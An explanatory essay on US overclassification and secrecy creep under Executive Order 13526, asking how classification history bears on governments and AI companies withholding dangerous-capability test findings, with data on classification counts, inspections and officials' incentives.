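# Overclassification and Secrecy Creep: What They Warn About Withholding AI Risk Findings

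## How official secrecy works, and where AI test results enter it

Overclassification means classifying information that should be public, or classifying information at a higher level or for longer than the reason for secrecy justifies. Secrecy creep is the gradual spread of secrecy, over years, to more information, more decision-makers and longer periods than the original reason covers. Most of the evidence on both comes from the United States, where critics inside and outside government have complained about them for decades.

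The same worry now applies to artificial intelligence. Governments and AI companies test whether models can help with serious harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and they don't publish everything they learn. A withheld AI risk finding is any such result or conclusion that its holder does not publish, whether or not an official has classified it. To judge whether American experience with secret files is a good guide to what will happen to these findings, readers need to know how classification works, what an AI test produces, and which withheld findings enter the classification system.

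### One memo under Executive Order 13526

Classification in the strict sense is a formal government decision that disclosing certain information would damage national security. Only people with a security clearance may then see that information. The American rules come almost entirely from presidential orders. The most notable exception is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which governs nuclear weapons information, according to Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). Barack Obama signed the current presidential order, *Executive Order 13526*, in 2009.

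The 2009 order was still in force in August 2026, when *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) described it as the source of the rules. Its author, Michael Thomas, directs the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which monitors classification across the executive branch. The order does not seem to have been replaced by early December 2026, though an amendment to a single clause would be easier to miss, and what follows uses the 2009 text. The 2026 changes were to how the order is carried out. ISOO revised the procedure for appeals. In October, the deputy secretary of war, Steve Feinberg, ordered a pilot of AI-aided classification tools, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* (2026).

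Suppose an engineer at a federal agency writes a ten-page memo in March 2026, and one paragraph describes an unrepaired flaw in software that runs part of the electricity grid. The engineer cannot classify this information. That power, called original classification authority, belongs to the President, the Vice President, agency heads and others the President designates, and officials to whom they have delegated it in writing. An employee, contractor or grantee who lacks the authority but thinks information needs classifying must protect it and send it to an agency that has the authority, which then has 30 days to decide.

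The official who receives the memo may classify the paragraph only if the government owns, produced or controls the information (work that others did for the government counts too). It must also fall into one of eight categories, among them vulnerabilities of infrastructure and weapons of mass destruction. And the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do. The level depends on how bad that damage could reasonably be:

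- Confidential, for "damage" to national security.
- Secret, for "serious damage".
- Top Secret, for "exceptionally grave damage".

An official with significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, and one in doubt about how high to classify it must choose the lower level. The order also forbids classifying anything to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. These rules do limit officials, but the decision still depends heavily on one person's estimate of harm. Harper calls the phrase "damage to the national security" vague and wants Congress to define it strictly.

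If the official chooses Secret, the memo must carry the level, the official's identity, a reason, and a date or event for declassification, when the restriction is lifted. It must also show which portions are secret, so the other nine and a half pages can stay unclassified. If the official can't settle on an earlier date, the memo stays secret for ten years by default, until March 2036, but the official can choose a period of up to 25 years, until March 2051.

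All of that is original classification, which happens once for this paragraph, but its marking can be copied into new documents for much longer. In 2028 an evaluator at another agency tests whether an AI model can exploit flaws of this kind, and quotes the paragraph in her report. She has a clearance but no authority to classify. She doesn't need that authority because her job is to carry the existing marking into the new document, which is called derivative classification. If she also draws on a second source that stays secret until 2051, her report takes the later date. If she instead works from a classification guide, an agency's written instructions on what to mark and how, the limit is normally 25 years from the date of her own document, so the period starts again in 2028.

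Derivative decisions, which copy an existing marking, vastly outnumber original ones, which require a fresh judgement. Harper cites ISOO's figures for 2017, the last year with a government-wide count. Agencies made 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones that year, or roughly 840 derivative decisions for each original one. ISOO stopped reporting the totals because the agencies' data were so poor, so the ratio is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

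The paragraph can be declassified in several ways, including by reaching its set declassification date. If the memo has permanent historical value, Executive Order 13526 declassifies it automatically on 31 December 2051, even if nobody has reviewed it, unless the agency head claims one of nine exemptions. One exemption covers "current vulnerabilities" of infrastructure, so the agency could use it only if the flaw still existed after 25 years. Exempted records are normally declassified within 50 years, but human sources, key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction and some extraordinary cases can be protected for longer. A leak does not automatically declassify anything.

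People can seek declassification before the scheduled date. Cleared holders of a document can challenge its marking internally, and the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) can require an agency to declassify information it classified in violation of the order. A member of the public can ask for a mandatory declassification review of a specific document, or request it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which opens agency records subject to listed exemptions. If a review request or internal challenge fails, the person who made it can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP). As Thomas of ISOO explains, the panel's rulings bind every agency and can be appealed only to the President. Congress also created an advisory body, the Public Interest Declassification Board, to promote the release of historically significant records.

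Documents that contain more than one agency's information are harder to release. The evaluator's 2028 report contains the first agency's paragraph, which gives that agency an "equity" in the report, meaning a claim to be consulted before anyone else releases it. Her own agency has to refer the report to the first agency and wait for an answer.

### What an AI evaluation produces

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can help with serious harm. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, describes the main methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Testers ask a model sets of questions, and a second model grades the answers using rubrics written by experts. They also give the model tools and a task, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Specialists probe it for weaknesses.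 In human uplift studies, testers compare how well people do a task with the model versus with existing tools such as internet search.

AI risk testing produces three things, and a reason for withholding one may not apply to the others. The conclusion is the judgement about risk, such as whether the model can give a novice meaningful help with a certain kind of attack. The supporting evidence is what a reader needs to check that judgement, such as the scores, the number of runs, human results on the same test, and the safeguards active at the time. The test materials are the questions, tasks, rubrics and the model's answers, along with the techniques used to elicit those answers.

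In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) reported that language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. From this evidence, it concluded that future models would probably be substantially more capable in the areas of concern. It did not publish the test materials, the 101 questions themselves, with the result. A reader can follow the trend without them, but has to trust that the questions measured anything relevant to a weapon.

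In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, including how much evidence should accompany a conclusion. They ask developers to connect their conclusions to the test evidence, to say in advance what result would "rule in" or "rule out" a worrying capability, and to report uncertainty and any notable disagreement over interpretation. They ask for far less of the test material itself, just one example question with a response and a description of how the testers elicited and graded the answers.

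The materials are the dangerous part because a grading rubric lists the components of a correct answer. When the question is how to carry out a step in making a pathogen, a good rubric is close to a set of expert-checked instructions. Elicitation techniques are also a risk, since a method that gets a model to reveal its most dangerous abilities to a tester will also work for an attacker. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) identifies such methods as potentially sensitive to share. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside evaluators may also learn how to get around a model's safeguards and where its safety filters are weak. A leak of that knowledge could directly help adversaries.

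Some AI tests carry legal risk even before their results are published. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers who study AI assistance in weapons development may inadvertently breach national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. They therefore often use harmless stand-ins, such as synthesising a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria. Stand-ins are safer to describe in public, but applying the results to the harmful task requires an extra inference.

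Publishing a test's questions can also ruin the test, even if it endangers nobody. If the questions or close variants get into a model's training data, its score may reflect memory rather than ability, a problem that *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls contamination. Protecting the measurement is a good reason to keep the questions private, but it doesn't justify hiding the score.

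In practice, the sorting can be fine-grained. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) names the chemical and biological tests for Meta's model and sorts them into three groups: public tests, private tests of dual-use skills, and private tests of workflows that map directly onto harmful agents or deliberate proxies for them. The release policy of *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of how readily models disclose risky biomedical information, divides the contents of a single test. It allows open release of the scoring rubric, analysis code, aggregate results, and descriptions of the 24 scenarios with placeholders for operational details. Prompts and responses that would still reveal those details require restricted access.

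A test's conclusion can sometimes be hazardous even without the materials behind it. If a developer announces that a particular model is good at a particular kind of attack, would-be attackers learn where to look. McCaslin and colleagues allow for such "attention hazards". They advise developers to leave the sensitive details out of the published report, show them to an independent third party, and include that party's statement in the report. Still, the usual argument for secrecy about AI tests is strongest for the materials and weaker for information closer to the conclusion.

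### Four ways to keep a finding from the public

An AI finding can stay out of sight through classification, statutory confidentiality, trade secrecy, or a plain decision not to publish.

The government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. Test results from a federal laboratory or a contractor can qualify. Under the order's wording, results from a company's private test of its own model cannot, unless the government acquires some ownership or control of them. Findings can also inherit a marking, as the evaluator's report did from the grid memo. Some tests are secret from the start. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 calls for "a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models, as quoted in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

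Statutory confidentiality comes from a law passed by the legislature that forbids disclosure or lets an agency refuse it. No classification official has to find that disclosure would damage national security. In 2026 the Pentagon proposed such a law, which would let the defense secretary withhold "controlled unclassified information" (CBS News, *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*, 2026). This material is not classified but requires safeguarding or limits on circulation (Mondaq, *New ISOO Guidance Directs Federal Agencies To Provide More CUI Guidance To Contractors*, 2026). The proposal suggests that the label alone does not reliably allow an agency to refuse a request for records.

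Trade secrecy protects information that is valuable to a company because competitors lack it. AI tests involve a lot of this information. Evaluators with deeper access to a model can work out details of its architecture, and Charnock and colleagues list non-disclosure agreements among the ordinary safeguards. Such an agreement may be meant to protect the model's design, but depending on its terms, it could also stop an evaluator from talking about what the model can do.

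A developer needs no legal ground to leave a result out of its report. Public bodies also choose what to publish. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute said that it kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, and that it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results. It later published broad conclusions. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents a first public overview of two years of government-led testing.

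A single test report could fall under several of these forms. But only classification brings the full procedure that the grid memo went through, with a responsible official, a stated harm, a date, and an appeals panel that can overrule the agency. The others may include parts of it. In September 2026, for example, ISOO told agencies to set a date or event for lifting controls on all controlled unclassified information. A company that decides to say nothing doesn't have to give a date or a reason unless a law or contract requires one. So statistics on classified documents leave out a good part of what the public doesn't know about AI risk, and reforms to classification would not make that part public.

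### The historical claims

Critics of American secrecy, including the bipartisan Moynihan Commission of 1997, have argued that the problem is the system itself rather than a few bad decisions. They claim that secrecy expands beyond its original justification, hides error and misconduct as well as genuine secrets, and is hard to reverse, so information stays secret after the reason for it has gone.

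Executive Order 13526 has a rule against each of these practices. Officials must leave doubtful cases unclassified, may not classify information to conceal lawbreaking or error, and may not keep any information classified indefinitely. The claims are therefore about what officials do despite the rules, and only the record of their decisions can show whether the claims are true.

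## What overclassification is and how it has been measured

Overclassification takes three forms: classifying information that doesn't meet the order's tests, classifying it at a higher level than the likely damage justifies, and keeping it classified after the danger has passed. All three could happen to the grid memo. If the official marks all ten pages Secret when only one paragraph describes the flaw, the other nine and a half pages are overclassified from the start. If the official marks the paragraph Top Secret, the public loses no further access, but an engineer with only a Secret clearance can no longer read about a flaw she may have to fix. And if every operator repairs the flaw in 2027, a marking that was justified in 2026 becomes overclassification for its remaining nine years. The share of records that are overclassified therefore depends on their age.

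Officials don't seem to base how long they classify information only on how long it is likely to stay sensitive. In 2011, agencies chose ten years or less for 70% of their original classification decisions, according to infoDOCKET's *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012). ISOO's *2017 Report to the President* puts that share at 30% for 2016 and 66% for 2017. Secrets are unlikely to have become so much shorter-lived in one year, and ISOO thought the cost of long-term protection probably explained the change.

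### Two hard cases

In *Testimony of Thomas Blanton*, Blanton (2016) questioned before a House committee whether a fact can still be secret after it has been in the newspaper. He directs the National Security Archive, a private group that requests and publishes government records. Officials had deemed some of Hillary Clinton's e-mails from her time as secretary of state Top Secret, and Blanton guessed that those exchanges began with press stories, such as a *New York Times* report on drone strikes in Pakistan in 2011. He thought it absurd that any newspaper reader could discuss the strikes when the secretary of state could not.

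But a leak does not lift classification, which is reasonable because official confirmation shows that the story is true and that the government accepts responsibility for what happened. That can matter a great deal when one country has bombed another's territory. The useful test is how much damage official disclosure would add to what publication has already done. An e-mail that only passes on the article would add almost none, so marking it Top Secret is overclassification, but one that confirms the intelligence behind the strike could add a lot.

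The other hard case is a harmless fact that becomes revealing when combined with others. Suppose a public purchasing notice names the utilities that use the flawed grid software, and a maintenance calendar shows when each utility's backup system is offline. Neither is secret, but a table that combines them would show an attacker where and when to strike. The order lets officials classify such a compilation if it reveals an association or relationship that the separate items don't, and if that relationship meets the usual standard. Officials can therefore legitimately classify the table but not the purchasing notice. This argument is easy to overuse, because almost any fact is revealing when combined with some other fact. An official who can't describe the relationship that the combination would expose hasn't met the test.

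Both cases call for judgement, and experienced reviewers disagree even about easier ones, so anyone measuring overclassification has no agreed set of correct decisions to compare against. Blanton described a 1986 paper on strategy towards the Soviet Union. Pentagon headquarters staff declassified one copy in full in 2010, but in November 2016 the Joint Staff refused to release parts of another. He also showed two copies of a White House e-mail addressed to Colin Powell, then deputy national security adviser. The same reviewer, working little more than a week apart, had blacked out the middle of the first and the top and bottom of the second, each time at the Secret level. He later told Blanton that different stories had been in the news each time.

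### What officials have guessed

The best-known figures are personal estimates, several of which Blanton collected. People who administered the system told the Moynihan Commission that 5 to 10% of classification was excessive. The commission gave more weight to Rodney McDaniel, a senior National Security Council official under Ronald Reagan, who thought that only 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets, which implies that 90% was excessive. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, said in 2004 that three quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified.

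None of these figures is based on a published sample or a written standard, and they may not measure the same thing. The administrators were judging their own work. Kean had read files on one subject, after the attacks, while leading an inquiry in which poor information sharing was a central issue. McDaniel's estimate was about the purpose of classification, and it's unclear whether he counted a real secret marked too high as legitimate. Blanton finds 90% about right for historical records, based on more than 50,000 information requests. But his group presumably asks for records it expects to be releasable, and old records have had the most time to become overclassified.

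Differences in the age of the material could explain only part of the gap between the 10% and 90% estimates, because Kean's material was recent. Much of the disagreement is probably about how much risk justifies keeping something secret.

Erwin Griswold gave no percentage, but his testimony is harder to attribute to self-interest because he was contradicting a case he had argued himself. In 1971, as Solicitor General, he asked the Supreme Court to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In a 1989 *Washington Post* article, he wrote that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from their publication. He added that there was massive overclassification and that classifiers worried mainly about embarrassment. However, he was writing with 18 years of hindsight, and a retired lawyer might not hear of harm to an intelligence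 source. His view is good evidence about the Pentagon Papers but much weaker evidence about the millions of routine documents that nobody has fought over in court.

### What inspectors have found

Congress sought firmer evidence through the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010. The Act required the inspector general of each department with original classification authority to carry out two evaluations, one by September 2013 and the other by September 2016. Each evaluation had to assess whether the department was following classification rules and identify practices that might contribute to persistent misclassification. The Justice Department's inspector general examined a sample of the department's classified documents and reported in 2013 that there was no indication of widespread misclassification, although officials persistently misunderstood parts of the process.

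That is a much milder picture than Kean's or McDaniel's, but the inspectors were asking a narrower question. A document classified according to an overcautious guide passes a compliance review, even if releasing it would harm nobody. ISOO described this effect in its 2017 report on declassification. Agencies got fairly high scores for their review programmes while releasing little, which ISOO attributed to reviewers correctly applying guidance that was too risk-averse. Compliance reviews are therefore likely to understate overclassification. The Act also didn't require a government-wide rate, and reviews of individual departments don't provide one.

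ISOO's own inspectors also sample documents. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) covers five agencies. The inspectors read 161 classified documents and found errors or discrepancies in 34% of them, or about 55 documents. If the 161 had been a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 161) ≈ 0.073

The error rate would then lie between roughly 27% and 41%, but there are several reasons not to apply this range to all classified records.

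The 34% figure covers several kinds of fault, so it is not an overclassification rate. The most common fault was citing "multiple sources" for a document's classification without listing them. Other documents had the wrong duration, or named the wrong classifier or source. Inspectors also checked whether documents were over- or underclassified, but ISOO published only the combined figure. The number that inspectors recognised as overclassified could be anywhere from none to about 55.

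The sample wasn't random either. Four of the five agencies mainly used other agencies' secrets, and inspectors had trouble finding documents to review. One agency had reported hundreds of classified documents, but most were e-mail replies and forwards. ISOO inspected training that year at the departments of Agriculture, Commerce and the Interior, the US Agency for International Development, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. These were probably the same five agencies, so the sample probably contains nothing from the CIA or the National Security Agency.

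Documents from one agency also tend to share the same mistakes, because their writers had the same training and used the same templates. If the correlation between documents from the same agency were a modest 0.1, a figure chosen for illustration, the 161 documents, at about 32 per agency, would carry only as much information as 39 independent ones. The margin of error would then double to about 15 points. The true margin is almost certainly wider than seven points, and it doesn't include the bias from leaving out the agencies that create the most secrets.

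ISOO's review of classification guides is smaller still. Of nine guides from the State Department, the Commerce Department and a defence research agency, eight were deficient. Three gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the reader. These flaws are perhaps more worrying than a badly marked memo, because a vague guide can produce the same mistake in every document that someone writes from it.

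Overclassification can also be measured by how often employees' formal challenges succeed. ISOO reported that employees made 721 challenges in 2017 and that agencies overturned the classification in whole or in part in 58 cases, or 8%. People presumably challenge the markings that look most doubtful, which should push the rate up, but the decision generally stays within the executive branch and often within the same agency, which should push it down. Few people use the procedure. There was about one challenge for every 68,000 derivative classification decisions, and six large intelligence agencies reported a total of three. The appeals panel, ISCAP, has a far higher reversal rate, but it hears cases that determined requesters have pursued for years.

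This evidence is enough to establish that overclassification is common. Even the administrators conceded that 5 to 10% of classification was excessive. Applied to the 49 million derivative decisions of 2017, the lower figure would mean almost 2.5 million excessive decisions in a year. This gives only a sense of scale, since the estimate dates from the 1990s and may not refer to derivative decisions. McDaniel's figure would mean 44 million. The inspections don't show which figure is closer to the truth. The Federation of American Scientists' *ISOO Reports Nine Percent Drop*, a commentary on ISOO's 2005 statistics, pointed out that no mechanism existed for determining what fraction of classification was illegitimate. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) still treats overclassification as a priority but offers no measurement of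 it.

### Counting decisions and costs

What the government did count, for decades, was how often officials classified something. The table gives selected fiscal years, which end on 30 September.

| Fiscal year | Original decisions | Derivative decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 2,030,770 | 9.8 million |
| 1997 | 158,788 | 6.4 million |
| 2014 | 46,800 | 77.5 million |
| 2015 | 53,425 | about 53 million |
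| 2016 | 39,240 | 55.2 million |
| 2017 | 58,501 | 49.4 million |

The first two rows come from ISOO's *1987 Annual Report* and *1997 Annual Report*. Total classification fell by 45% between those years, as the Cold War ended, though not steadily. Steven Aftergood, a long-standing critic of government secrecy, wrote in *Government still too good at keeping secrets* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997) that new classification had dropped to a record low of about 3 million actions a year. ISOO's count for fiscal 1997 was more than twice that, so he may have been using an earlier year. Original decisions then rose again, to 220,926 in fiscal 2000, according to ISOO's *2000 Annual Report*.

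The huge rise in derivative decisions after that is partly due to a change in counting. In fiscal 2009, ISOO told agencies to include classified e-mails and other electronic products that many had previously left out, and the reported total rose from about 23 million to about 55 million in a single year. Officials were certainly writing more electronic documents too, but nobody can separate that growth from the effect of the new rule. Comparing 1997 with 2017 is therefore nearly useless for measuring how much more secretive the government became.

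Comparisons within the later period are safer, and they show a decline. Derivative decisions fell by 3% in fiscal 2014 (Price, 2015, *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President (FY2014)*), fell by another 32% in 2015 (infoDOCKET, 2016, *Access to Information*), rose by 5% in 2016 (Price, 2017, *National Archives*), and fell by 10% in 2017. ISOO described the 2017 fall as the first in four years, which contradicts its earlier announcements.

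These numbers are imprecise in any case. Agencies estimated their derivative decisions by sampling, and ISOO called the data "problematic" to collect and analyse. It had more confidence in the counts of original decisions. The number of officials authorised to make original decisions fell from 6,721 in 1987 to 1,661 in 2024, but this is weak evidence of restraint. Some of those officials had not classified anything in over a decade, so removing their authority would change nothing, and a single original decision can go into a guide that thousands of people apply.

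The series ends in 2017. Mark Bradley, then ISOO's director, suspended the forms on which agencies reported decisions and costs in *Reporting Waiver Granted for Fiscal Year (FY) 2018 Statistics* (2018). He explained in ISOO's *2018 Report to the President* that the office needed uniform and accurate data that reflected how agencies worked in a digital environment. Unredacted's *ISOO’s FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019) noted that the report shrank from 69 pages to 12. ISOO waived the forms again for 2020 and planned a shorter questionnaire for 2021. The annual report for fiscal 2024, the latest that ISOO had announced by late November 2026, counts officials with original classification authority but not classification decisions. Bradley had good grounds for distrusting the old figures, but because the counts stopped, nobody outside the government has been able to tell for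 most of a decade whether classification is rising or falling.

The spending figures have a similar history. ISOO put government spending on classification at about $2.7 billion for 1995 and $18.39 billion for 2017, roughly a fourfold rise after inflation. Contractors spent another $1.49 billion in 2017. Most of the government's money went on vetting staff, guarding buildings, protecting computer systems and managing security. These figures cover the protection of all secrets, justified or not, and they don't track the number of classification decisions. Spending rose by 9% in 2017 while derivative decisions fell by 10%.

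ISOO still collects some cost data but has trouble interpreting it. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations in 2021, $714 million in 2022, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. ISOO could not say whether the drop from 2021 to 2023 was real or a matter of accounting.

### The case that underprotection is worse

Many people who work with secrets doubt that overclassification is the main problem. The Public Interest Declassification Board got a number of negative comments when it showed agencies its reform proposals. In the board's *Transforming the Security Classification System* (2012), its chair told the president that there was "little recognition among Government practitioners" of a fundamental problem. The board read this as bureaucratic resistance, but it could also be the judgement of people who know how much harm a leak can do.

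Defenders of strong protection argue that an agency can release an overclassified document next year, with the public losing only some time, but can't take back the name of an informant. If one wrongly released paragraph can get someone killed, a sensible official will accept many needless secrets to prevent it, and even a high overclassification rate might be justified. Gabriel Schoenfeld's *Necessary Secrets* (2010) defends strong protection and argues for prosecuting some disclosures of classified information, including by the press.

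The asymmetry holds for a single document, but less clearly for the system as a whole. Kean argued that too much secrecy had helped leave the country open to the September 11 attacks, and declassifying the files later cannot reverse that kind of harm. Needless secrets may also weaken the protection of necessary ones. The board linked overclassification to the growing number of unauthorised disclosures, on the theory that people stop respecting markings they see on everything. Blanton also questioned the government's priorities, noting that officials were hunting for secrets in old e-mails when hackers had stolen millions of security clearance files from its personnel office.

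The disagreement is therefore largely about whether extra classification improves safety. The board asserted the link with leaks without measuring it, and defenders of caution haven't measured how much harm the extra secrecy prevents. ISOO's inspectors look for underclassified documents too, but the 2024 report counts them in the same 34% as overclassified ones, so it doesn't show which mistake is more common, let alone which does more damage.

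## Why secrecy systems expand

The Moynihan Commission, only the second inquiry into American secrecy that Congress had created by law, thought overclassification came from the ordinary behaviour of government offices, not just from careless officials. If so, better training alone probably wouldn't fix most of the problem.

Congress set up the Moynihan Commission in 1994 to find ways to classify less and protect the remaining secrets better. Its chairman was Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democratic senator from New York. The commission's *Report of the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy* (1997) lists twelve members, including some who were not natural critics of the security agencies, such as Jesse Helms, a very conservative Republican senator, and John Deutch, who had recently led the CIA. The report was nevertheless unanimous, Moynihan told a Senate committee in *Testimony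 of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan* (1997).

### Secrecy as regulation

The commission's central idea was that secrecy is a form of government regulation. Ordinary regulations govern how citizens behave, and since 1935 the federal government has had to publish them. Moynihan added in *Chairman's Foreword* that a 1946 law lets citizens question these rules and challenge them in court. A secrecy decision controls what citizens may know, and nobody tells them what is being withheld.

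Too much secrecy usually provokes less opposition than too much ordinary regulation. A factory owner who thinks a pollution limit is too strict can read it, complain to Congress and sue. A power company's customers can't complain when an official needlessly classifies advice on preventing blackouts, because they don't know the advice exists. The commission concluded in its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* that the secrecy system "will perpetuate itself absent outside intervention".

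The comparison is slightly imperfect, because a blacked-out paragraph shows readers that something is missing, ISOO published yearly counts of classification decisions, and historians often request records whose existence they can only guess at. It still helps explain why the public puts so little pressure on officials to cut secrecy. It doesn't explain why officials want so much secrecy, so the commission turned to Max Weber for that.

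The German sociologist Max Weber studied the permanent offices that had spread through European government in the nineteenth century. Officials usually know more about their subject than the politicians who supervise them. This gives officials power, because a legislature that can't check what they say has to rely on them. Sharing what they know would reduce that power, so they have a reason to keep information secret even if nobody outside would misuse it. Harper's *Weber Official Secrets and Bureaucratic Warfare* (2009) translates a passage in which Weber accepted that secrecy is justified in some areas, but claimed that bureaucracies defend it fanatically beyond those areas and welcome "a poorly informed and hence a powerless legislature".

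Weber described a general tendency but did not measure its strength, and his argument fits some needless secrets badly. *Rethinking Classification*, the chapter of the Moynihan Commission's report on how officials create secrets, describes an intelligence agency's memo inviting employees' families to a "family day". The agency classified it Confidential because the person who signed it was working under cover, although it could have just left out the name. When the commission's staff asked why certain briefing slides were classified, one reply was "This is just the way we prepare our materials." Hiding a family day gave no one any obvious power, so habit and fear of punishment are better explanations.

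### What an official risks

In *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability*, a 2011 Brennan Center for Justice report, Elizabeth Goitein and David Shapiro blame overclassification on lopsided incentives. An official who fails to protect a real secret risks serious penalties and public condemnation, while one who classifies a harmless fact risks almost nothing, because the damage falls on many people and is hard to trace to any one decision.

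Goitein and Shapiro quote a 1956 finding by a Defense Department committee, chaired by Charles Coolidge, that superiors might severely criticise a subordinate for releasing sensitive information but rarely criticised anyone for overprotecting it. A House subcommittee under John Moss made a similar complaint in 1958. Formal penalties have since become tougher. Richard Nixon's order allowed a reprimand for repeated abuse, Jimmy Carter's added suspension and dismissal, and Barack Obama's also covers negligent overclassification. Yet as of 2011, Goitein and Shapiro found no sign that any classifier had ever lost a job, or even the authority to classify, for overclassifying.

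In fiscal 2005, ISOO visited 18 agencies and found that seven had no self-inspection programme and another seven had programmes that didn't review any classified documents.

Lack of time also leads officials to overclassify. Working out whether a release could do harm takes thought, while many classified computer systems offered default markings in a drop-down menu. Former officials in the office of the secretary of defense admitted to classifying virtually all their papers on pending decisions. Goitein and Shapiro also blame agency culture, poor training and the lack of any reward for challenging a marking. They name two other motives, hiding misconduct and pushing a policy through with less interference.

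A simple model shows how far unequal penalties can separate an official's interests from the public's. The official withholds information when

p(R) × C(R) > p(S) × C(S)

Here p(R) is the chance that an official is punished for releasing the information, and C(R) is how much that punishment would harm them. The terms p(S) and C(S) are the same quantities for needlessly keeping it secret.

Suppose an official is deciding whether to release a page of maintenance advice from the grid memo. The numbers are invented. Publication would save power companies $500,000 in breakdowns, but it would also have a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping an attacker do $50 million of damage, an expected loss of $50,000. On average, society would gain $450,000, so the page should be public.

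The official faces different incentives. Releasing the page carries a 1 in 500 chance that a superior will object, whether or not an attack follows, and end the official's promising career at a cost of $400,000. The expected penalty for release is therefore $800. Withholding the page needlessly carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a reprimand that costs the official $5,000, so the expected penalty is 50 cents. The official withholds the page to avoid an expected loss of $800, and the public loses $450,000 as a result.

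| Invented case | Expected penalty for release | Expected penalty for needless secrecy | Official's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | $800 | $0.50 | Withhold |
| Auditors catch 1 in 100 needless secrets | $800 | $50 | Withhold |
| The same audits, and an honest mistake in releasing costs $10,000 | $20 | $50 | Release |

With these numbers, a hundredfold increase in the chance of catching needless secrecy isn't enough to make release the safer choice for the official. The official must also have less to fear from an honest mistake. Goitein and Shapiro propose spot audits to catch needless secrecy and protection for derivative classifiers who leave ambiguous information unclassified.

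The gentler penalties needn't lead to reckless releases. Suppose the page were far more dangerous, and releasing it had a 1 in 10 chance of helping an attacker and a 1 in 10 chance of getting the official punished. Even a $10,000 penalty would then have an expected cost of $1,000. Auditors would have no reason to punish the official for withholding such a page, so the official would still keep it secret.

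Taken literally, the model wrongly predicts that officials will withhold nearly everything. Officials want credit for good news, need to share information to get work done, and often care about the public. The model fits best when releasing a page would benefit no one in the office.

In *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* (2011), a commentary on the Brennan Center report, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) doubts that many classifiers knowingly withhold information they think should be public. But the model doesn't require bad faith, because a cautious person can sincerely overestimate a danger they would have to answer for. FAS objects more strongly to Goitein and Shapiro's proposal that classifiers explain each decision in writing. Officials can usually think of a rationale, even for a questionable decision, so FAS would rather have people with different biases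 review the decisions.

The model, in which officials overclassify out of fear, can probably also account for unpunished leaks. According to *After the Fall*, part of the commission's historical appendix, there was effectively no penalty for giving secrets to the press, and leakers often saw some reward. The likely reason is that leakers are usually anonymous, so their chance of punishment is low, while an official who formally approves a release can be identified.

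Inquiries decades apart found direct evidence that penalties are unequal, but the claim that this inequality causes much of the overclassification is an inference. The closest thing to a test involved effort rather than punishment. The National Security Council changed its e-mail system so that staff couldn't send or print an internal message until they had certified whether it needed classifying. A former official told the Moynihan Commission that this had contributed to a fall in classification there. This is only one person's judgement about one office, but it suggests that staff had been marking many messages without considering whether they needed classifying.

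Unequal penalties can keep secrecy too high, but they don't necessarily make it rise. If the penalties stay the same, officials have no new reason to withhold a larger share of what they write. Secrecy spreads only if one decision to withhold information leads to others.

### How one marking reaches more information

Secrecy systems expand most simply through copying, when someone classifies a new document because it repeats classified information. When the Moynihan Commission reported, about three million government and industry employees could make these derivative classification decisions. Most had little or no formal training, and some didn't know they were classifying anything.

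Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each year people copy a secret paragraph from every document containing it into two new ones. One document becomes three after a year, nine after two and 243 after five. There are more secret documents but still only one secret, so this becomes secrecy creep only when the marking spreads to the harmless text around the paragraph.

Some derivative classifiers have created new secrets when they were supposed to be copying old ones. A former head of ISOO said that many seemed unaware that they couldn't classify information unless an original classifier had already done so. Goitein and Shapiro also report that in one year, ISOO found that nearly a third of the documents it reviewed didn't properly show which portions were classified.

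Classification guides can spread a decision even faster. The Moynihan Commission found thousands of guides, many hundreds of pages long. The Defense Department alone reported more than 2,000, mostly about weapons systems. Some guides contradicted each other, and some ignored information that was already public. Officials trying to protect weapons had also classified details of the weapons' logistics and administrative support, although it was doubtful that disclosure could do harm.

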